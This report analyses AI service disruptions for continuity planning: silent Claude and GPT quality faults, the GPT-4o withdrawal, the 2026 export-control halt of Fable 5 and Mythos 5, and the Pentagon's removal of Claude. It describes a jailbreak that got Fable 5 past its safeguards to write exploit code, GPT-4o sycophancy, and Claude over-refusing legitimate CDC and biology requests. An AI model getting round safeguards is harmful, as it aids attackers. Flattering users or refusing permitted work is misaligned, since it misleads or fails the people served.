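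Sycophancy affected nearly everyone who used GPT-4o, so complaints accumulated within days. Faults that affect only a fraction of requests can last much longer. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. None involved a change to the weights, so loading an earlier model would not have fixed them.

The longest fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for very long documents. Anthropic estimates that this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at only 0.18% for customers who used Claude through Amazon and stayed below 0.0004% for those who used it through Google.

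Small shares of requests can still mean large shares of users. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If a fraction q of requests goes astray at random, the chance that someone who sends k requests is affected at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 0.8%, that chance reaches 30% after 45 requests. In practice the errors clustered, because once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. Some people were therefore affected much more than average.

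The second fault came from a misconfigured server update on 25 August. It occasionally caused the models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or to make obvious errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Willison quoted a status notice according to which Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours. He found the case notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

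The third fault, the bug that the old patch had hidden, disrupted the way Claude chose its next word. Anthropic confirmed it only in Claude Haiku 3.5, where engineers reversed the change on 4 September. They reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar symptoms. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic dates the start of the problem to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another.

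### Why detection took so long

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

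There is a statistical reason too. Suppose a model answers a proportion p of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers that proportion by d. To distinguish the drop from chance, engineers need roughly

n ≈ 8p(1 − p) / d²

questions before the change and the same number after it. Suppose that Claude normally gets 80% right and that the routing fault turned half the affected answers from right to wrong. At 0.8% of requests, the drop is 0.4 percentage points and n is about 80,000. At 16%, the drop is eight points and 200 questions are enough. Even 80,000 questions would reveal nothing if engineers sent them to a test server that didn't have the routing fault. Anthropic has since said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

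Faults are easier to catch when monitoring tools can count them automatically. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company's monitoring tools, rather than a public outcry, had alerted it to a rise in the number of answers flagged for their content.

### The damage window

In an ordinary outage, the organisation usually learns of the failure within minutes, and most of the downtime is repair. Silent degradation needs a longer measure, which starts with the fault:

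damage window = detection time + repair time

For GPT-4o, detection took about three days and the rollback about one. Halving the detection time would have saved about 36 hours, compared with 12 for halving the rollback time. The corrupted text in Sonnet 4 is a more extreme example, because it lasted eight days and Anthropic reversed the change on the day it reports identifying the problem. Since recovery time counts from the event, no RTO would have been short enough for a company that could tolerate bad answers for only five days.

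The providers' records for 2025 and 2026 contain several such windows.

| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5: word selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
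| GPT-5.2 Thinking: less reasoning by accident | 10 January 2026 | 4 February | 25 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The 30 days for the routing fault end when Anthropic began deploying the fix. The fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's, and Amazon's customers were still waiting for it then. The shortest window in the table is four days, whereas Grok's outage on 3 September 2026, the longest of the three that day, lasted about three and a half hours.

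Length alone exaggerates the harm, since most of these faults spoiled only some answers. If r(t) is the number of requests per hour and q(t) the share that the fault affects, the number of affected answers over a window of W hours is

∫₀ᵂ q(t) r(t) dt

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests during its first 24 days. With steady traffic, that is as many requests as a total failure of 4.6 hours would affect. The last six days affected more than that if the average share was above 3.2%. A company could use this measure to set a limit in wrong answers instead of hours.

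The spring 2026 cases suggest that detection is still difficult. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 faults, but the new problems were in Claude Code and related products and did not affect companies that called the models directly through the API. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first its tests and its employees' own use did not reproduce the problems. The bug that discarded reasoning had passed human and automated reviews. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated experiment hid it from staff in most cases. Anthropic had made the switch to less reasoning deliberately and told users about it, and it reversed the decision when they said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

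OpenAI's mistake with GPT-5.2 Thinking was simpler. While shortening the reasoning time for two settings, the company accidentally shortened it for Extended too, the setting people choose when accuracy matters more than speed. Restoring a setting takes little work, so most of the 25 days probably passed before anyone identified the mistake. OpenAI's release notes list no further rollback of a ChatGPT model between then and 18 August 2026.

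### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost the old models, and existing conversations opened in the nearest new equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

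Nothing was wrong by the usual measures, since ChatGPT was running, users' conversations were intact, and the replacement was stronger at programming and complex reasoning. But one user whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and "emotional nuance", and found that GPT-5's differences interfered with that work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another, who credited the old model with help through anxiety and depression. GPT-4o was hard to replace for these people, although OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as an obvious substitute. They also first used GPT-5 on 7 August, when the program that chooses between its fast and slow modes was broken for part of the day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result.

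Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that they regained it over the weekend. On 12 August he announced that all paying users would have it by default and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, VentureBeat reported.

Only paying users got the model back, and they now knew that OpenAI could remove it and was watching usage to decide how long to keep it. Anyone who had depended on the model for emotional support could no longer be sure it would stay available. OpenAI also had a safety reason to move people off it. In a post shortly before the launch, which Willison quotes, the company admitted that GPT-4o had in some cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people who most wanted the old model may therefore have included some whom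 it served badly, and a business impact analysis (BIA) that counted only lost access would have missed this.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying subscribers could choose a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted. It could also still represent many people, since 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025 would be 700,000.

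OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o in August partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work. For a permanent withdrawal, that transition time is more useful to a planner than the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), since the model is not coming back. Individual subscribers had 15 days from the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations that had built custom assistants on GPT-4o could keep using it in them until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement.

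## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone that night. Users had a few hours' notice at most, compared with the 15 days OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers before it permanently removed GPT-4o. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were working normally at the time. Their return depended on a new safeguard that Anthropic had yet to build, and on officials who had not published what they would accept.

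### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When classifiers in Fable 5, the public version, detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, they passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and only members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it. The project gives security teams and infrastructure companies early access to models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

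The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

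| Date and New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, 1:00 p.m. | Officials reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts the suspension on its status page |
| 9:59 p.m. | Requests to Fable 5 begin to fail |
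| Friday 26 June | The government allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at the company who reported the 90-minute deadline and said officials gave no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates of the return.

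The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running, and the binding order arrived almost three hours later. That evening, Willison (2026) had a program send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. A business impact analysis (BIA) has no name for this interval between order and shutdown, since nobody sets a target time for a breakdown. The interval matters for an ordered halt because any harm the order is meant to prevent can continue until the system stops.

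### Why everyone lost access

The directive barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the models without a licence. Under US export law, letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the country counts as a "deemed export", so the ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not require a full shutdown, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for all users. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud business also withdrew them in every region at Anthropic's request.

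A provider can easily block one customer or one country at its access interface, but an ordinary account does not record the holder's citizenship. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, argues that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to prove that it and its business customers could exclude everyone else. It adds that this would have been far harder in practice, since other companies host and resell the models. A partial ban therefore became a total halt because Anthropic did not know its users' citizenship. Collecting that information would make a future halt narrower but reduce every user's privacy.

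The partial clearance of 26 June avoided the problem because Anthropic had to check only which organisation an account belonged to. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations and allowed their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 too, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

### How long each group waited

Counting from the failure of Willison's requests, the groups were without their models for these periods:

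| Group | Model | Return | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US organisations | Mythos 5 | Between 26 and 30 June | About 14 to 18 days |
| Users of Anthropic's own website, apps and API | Fable 5 | 1 July | 18 to 19 days |
| Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Fable 5 | Soon after 1 July | At least 18 days |
| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | Not before 30 June | At least 17 days |

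The first row is a range because the government gave its approval on 26 June and Anthropic then had to reconnect each organisation, finishing by 30 June. The last row is open-ended because Anthropic was still negotiating for the remaining partners on 30 June, and its announcement the next day that both models were back did not list who had access.

The public had access to Fable 5 for just over three days before losing it for more than 18. Even with no further failures, the model's availability over the following year would have been about 95%. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* lists the suspension as the longest Anthropic incident in 12 months, at 19 days compared with a typical five hours. The status notice, reproduced in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), classed it as "Minor". That label makes some sense for Anthropic's service as a whole, since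 every other model was running, but customers who needed Fable 5 could not have used the label to judge the impact.

### Who came back first

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that on 26 June Anthropic described the first group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The group had more than 100 members, including many of the largest US companies. A business impact analysis would probably also have put them first. If attackers find a flaw in a power company's software before its staff do, many people may lose electricity, whereas most members of the public could wait three weeks for a more capable model.

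The losses caused by the withdrawal do not fully explain the order in which access was restored. The more dangerous model, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, came back first, and the public had to wait for the version that had them. The government was also weighing how likely each recipient was to misuse the model or let somebody else obtain it. A business impact analysis (BIA) does not account for those risks because it ranks activities by what happens when they stop.

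Access also depended on nationality. Herrera and Nolan report that earlier in the year the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Anthropic's previous Mythos model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June. The clearance of 26 June covered roughly half that number, all of them American. On 30 June, a foreign company that defended a national telephone network was still waiting for Mythos 5, while anyone with a Claude account could use Fable 5 again the next day.

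The government did not explain how it chose the organisations, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. A company could estimate its own losses accurately and still not know how soon it would get access. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose releases were also under government review, supported extensive testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

### What stayed available

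Anthropic announced that access to all its other models would continue, including Opus 4.8, the strongest model generally available before Fable 5. The failed requests in Willison's log returned a message recommending Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was largest on long, complex tasks, so Opus 4.8 was probably least adequate as a substitute for the agents that had gained most from the upgrade.

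The exemption also covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners had used since April, although Anthropic did not name it. When Mythos 5 launched, the company had told those partners to expect it to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. Partners that kept access to the older model therefore had a close substitute throughout, but organisations hoping to join the programme did not.

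Two software companies that had built Fable 5 into their products handled the withdrawal differently. Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents, switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). At Netlify, which hosts websites, requests for Fable 5 failed. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify posted a notice more than six hours after the cut-off and marked the incident as resolved two days later, 16 days before Fable 5 returned. Customers whose programs still requested Fable 5 by name would have kept getting errors after the incident was marked as resolved.

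The fallback, Opus 4.8, also failed during the suspension. It returned overload errors for about 1.7 hours on 17 June, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and several Claude models had problems at the same time on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Displaced Fable 5 users may have added to the load, but Claude had similar faults in other months. An organisation that had moved everything to Opus 4.8 on 12 June and stopped looking for alternatives would have had neither model on the morning of 17 June.

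### The case for and against the halt

To judge a halt, one has to weigh the harm it prevents against the losses that a BIA counts. Let p be the amount by which the halt lowers the chance of a serious attack, H the damage from such an attack, L the daily loss to users and T the number of days. The halt does more good than harm if

pH > LT

With invented figures of $10 billion for H, $20 million for L and 18 days for T, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 3.6 percentage points. The two sides disagreed mostly about p.

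Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the models' reported abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on such grounds unprecedented. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". If officials believed that anyone with an account could use a uniquely capable hacking tool, it was reasonable to cut off access before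 investigating.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique. It said the flaws in Amazon's report were minor and mostly simple, and that eight other models could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If that is right, foreign intelligence services already had whatever the halt kept from them, and p was close to zero however large H might be.

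Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, read Amazon's report and agreed that it showed only ordinary defensive work, though Anthropic had shared the report with her. The tests also cover only the jailbreak that Amazon found. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress, in a brief first trial, towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most of what the safeguards block. The reported technique was thus weak grounds for a halt, but it was not far-fetched to worry that somebody would find a better one.

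Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop new models altogether. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute, according to the copy of its statement in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

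Security executives focused on L, the daily loss. *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to lift the controls because they had taken "the best models away from defenders". Nearly 150 people had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses and test their defences, and had only a short time to do so before attackers gained similar tools. Edgard Capdevielle, the head of an industrial security firm, told SC Media that attackers ignore the policies defenders have to follow.

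The signatories weaken their argument by also writing that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many signatories use other models for this work every day. If attackers could easily replace Fable 5, so could most defenders. Halting an easily replaced model therefore prevents little harm and causes little disruption. Halting a model far ahead of the rest may prevent serious harm, but its legitimate users will also lose the most. The letter contains no estimate of how many flaws went unfixed because of the halt, so the loss to defenders is plausible but unmeasured.

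### Why nobody could set a recovery time

A recovery time objective (RTO) works when the people who set it control the repair or can at least estimate how long it will take. Lutnick's letter required a licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in NewsTimes (2026). Anthropic could decide how many engineers to assign to a new safeguard, but it could not control how long officials would take to review the safeguard or whether they would approve it.

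The restart condition was also unclear at first. Sacks wrote that the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan describe a much harder demand, for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts believe no AI model can currently meet that standard.

The difference between those two conditions decides whether a recovery time exists at all. Suppose that each round of repair, testing and review takes d days, and that officials accept the result with probability s. If s stays the same from one round to the next,

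expected wait = d / s

With four-day rounds and a one-in-three chance of approval in each, the average wait is 12 days, and there is a 13% chance of waiting more than 20. If officials insist on a perfect safeguard, the chance of approval, s, is practically zero and the expected wait has no limit, however fast the engineers work. A customer could reasonably have planned for the first case, but the only sensible plan for the second was to treat the model as permanently gone.

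Public forecasts during the suspension were too optimistic. On the first weekend, Sacks thought the two sides should easily resolve the matter, but by Tuesday 16 June talks in Washington had ended without agreement. That Thursday, Anthropic's head of international business, Chris Cauri, told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return "in the coming days", but Fable 5 did not return for another 13 days. US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz, but even after the partial clearance it was unclear what the company had done to satisfy them.

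A provider can still set targets for its own share of the work, such as the time to reproduce a reported jailbreak, block it and hand over test results. Anthropic has since promised to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two criteria.

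An agreed scale of jailbreak severity could shorten a future halt by settling beforehand which jailbreaks justify one. However, the version Anthropic published on 30 June did not include a score at which a government should stop a model, or a test that a repaired model should pass before it restarts.

### What had changed when Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, examined the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the halt. According to Anthropic, the testers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

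Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and its monitoring might notice dozens of similar requests. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. The evidence was enough to show that engineers had fixed the reported fault, but not that the model was safe.

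The new classifier also diverts more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that within days some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The coding complaints match Anthropic's warning, but the biology complaints are harder to interpret because Fable 5 had sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8 since its launch.

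An ordinary recovery point objective (RPO) cannot describe this kind of return. The underlying model probably came back as it was on 12 June, since Anthropic announced no change to it, but the safeguards were newer. Restoring the exact earlier state would have defeated the purpose of the halt. Because of the new safeguards, a customer that had tested its software against Fable 5 in the second week of June had to test it again in July, and the time spent retesting counts toward its work recovery time (WRT).

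### Planning for a later withdrawal

Forrester judged that the halt was unlikely to have substantially damaged businesses, because it came so soon after the release. Many organisations had access for internal testing, but most businesses had not yet built the model into their products in any meaningful way. The research firm Gartner agrees in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* that the immediate effect was limited because service had lasted only three days. Anthropic had described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that was the number who could use it, and far fewer can have come to depend on it by the Friday.

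Forrester warns that the next withdrawal may come later in a model's life. If a company moves 2% of its AI work to a new model each week, a withdrawal after three days affects about 1% of that work, while a withdrawal after six months affects about half. The harm from the June withdrawal is therefore a poor guide to the harm from a similar order against an established model.

Forrester recommends that companies list every process that calls a specific model by name, design their software so they can redirect the work, and test the alternatives in advance. It advises against replacing an American provider with a foreign one, because that exchanges one government's control for another's, but sees some value in a foreign provider as a backup. A second American provider would have helped in June, when GPT-5.5 remained on sale. That provider might not have matched Fable 5 for long, because OpenAI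 limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the administration's request. Government policy can therefore disrupt several providers even if they share no equipment.

Gartner gives more detail on what to do on the day. It tells companies to rank the affected work by business criticality, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model, and to deal first with mission-critical processes and those that run with little supervision. Criticality is already part of any BIA, and dependence on the model is the opposite of substitutability. Gartner adds autonomy and reversibility, which measure how much damage a weaker substitute could do before anyone noticed and whether staff could undo it.

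Suppose a company ran two processes on Fable 5. One drafts replies that an employee reads before sending, and the other changes customers' accounts overnight without supervision. An ordinary BIA might give both a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) of one day. The drafting process can move to Opus 4.8 immediately because the employee will catch most mistakes. The account process should wait until somebody has tested it with Opus 4.8, even if that takes most of the day.

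Gartner therefore warns companies not to let their vendors choose the substitute. Notion's automatic switch to Opus 4.8 suits the first process, while an error message like the one Willison received is safer for the second, because the work stops until a person decides. Gartner would pause processes that cannot tolerate lower quality or different behaviour, and it expects some to return to human staff rather than move to a lesser model. Its ranking has no time limits, so a company still needs the MTD to know how long such a pause can last.

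## Removing Claude from US military systems in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a government order. The US military took about seven months to stop using Claude, because it kept the model running while it prepared other models to replace it. Replacement time is the time from the decision to remove a model until a substitute does its work at an acceptable level. It can be far longer than the time needed to switch the model off, so planners have to estimate it separately.

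### What the government ordered

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 26 February, Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

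The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the military six months, Fortune (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes his order that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The deadline later moved, and officials narrowed the contractor ban so that it covered only work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

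| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a second memo and restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the ban | 29 September |
| 27 August | A trial court in California rules against the government | 29 September |
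| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the ban | 29 September |

Two courts were involved because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the designation made under one of them. The second memo, issued a week later, is almost identical to the first but omits the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The ruling probably led to this change, which incidentally gave everyone 27 more days.

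The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court considering the other law, reasoned in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April that suspending the ban would make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during a war. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, but it accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier. A month later the appeals court found by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for its security finding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

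Neither final ruling required the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the litigation affected the timetable only slightly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The military ban was still in effect in December 2026.

### The exemptions and a business impact analysis

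CBS News first reported the 6 March memo, which required commanders to remove Claude from military systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. They had to do so "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Davies reserved for herself the right to grant exemptions, and would consider them only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan. Exemptions were also only for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

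These criteria resemble parts of a business impact analysis (BIA).

| Step in a BIA | Equivalent in the removal orders | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| List activities and how long each can stop | Identify "mission-critical activities" | One deadline applies to every activity |
| Find what each activity depends on | Search systems for Anthropic's products | The search starts from the product, not the activity |
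| Identify a fallback | Show that "no viable alternative exists" | The criterion does not say how much worse an alternative may be |
| Have senior managers approve the limits | Davies approves each exemption | The unit has to plan for the risk of keeping Claude as well as the loss from removing it |

The word "viable" matters most. Analysts could almost always sort intelligence reports by hand, so a strict reader would say that an alternative exists. A unit commander might reply that manual sorting is not viable if it takes four days and the information is useful for only one. A BIA would settle the argument with a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) and a minimum acceptable level of service, both agreed before anyone applied for an exemption.

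Those writing a removal order also have to consider the harm from leaving the model in place, which a business impact analysis (BIA) leaves out. This harm and the harm from removing the model can both be greatest in the same system. If Claude supported missile defence, a compromised model could do exceptional damage, which is a reason to remove it early, but so could losing it without a substitute, which is a reason to grant an exemption. The mitigation plan is the natural place to resolve this conflict, for example by having a person check every answer until a substitute is ready.

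### What replacing a model involves

A new supplier first needs approval. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 Claude also received cloud authorisations for sensitive unclassified work. A company that began the same 18-month vetting in March 2026 would have finished in September 2027, a year after the deadline. The Pentagon therefore had to choose from suppliers that were already approved or close to it.

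ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* describes few substitutes for Claude at the start of the phase-out. xAI had recently signed an agreement to put its Grok model on classified networks, but Axios' sources doubted that it was an equivalent replacement. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were available only on unclassified systems, and talks were under way to extend their use.

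Engineers then have to connect the new model to the software that used the old one. The military's best-known use of Claude was in the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence. Analysts used Claude through Maven, so the switch depended on Palantir as well as the Pentagon.

Other uses were harder to find. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to look for Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often buy from one another, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. Compiling an accurate list of the programs that need a replacement model can therefore be complicated.

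Testing has to show that the substitute does the same work and doesn't refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this. A military unit that moves to another company's model may need a similar adjustment, even if the model scores well on general tests.

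The final stage is retraining staff. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that engineers can swap models on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the people who use them takes much longer. Staff have learned which instructions work and which mistakes to look for, and some of that knowledge applies only to the old model.

### How long the substitution took

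The military kept using Claude during the first weeks of the removal. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the military used it in operations against Iran after the ban. According to Capital Brief, The Washington Post's sources described Claude as a key part of the campaign because Maven was helping to identify and rank targets. If Hegseth had demanded an immediate stop, the military would have had to change Maven during the war.

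More than three months after the ban, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If "months ago" means at least two months, replacing Claude in Maven took no more than about four and a half months.

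The rest seems to have gone more slowly. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report of 26 August, reported that 90% of products had been removed, two weeks before Michael gave the same figure for work on classified systems. Both numbers are rounded and they measure different things, so they don't prove that progress had stopped. But they fit a common pattern in which the last few systems take a disproportionate share of the time.

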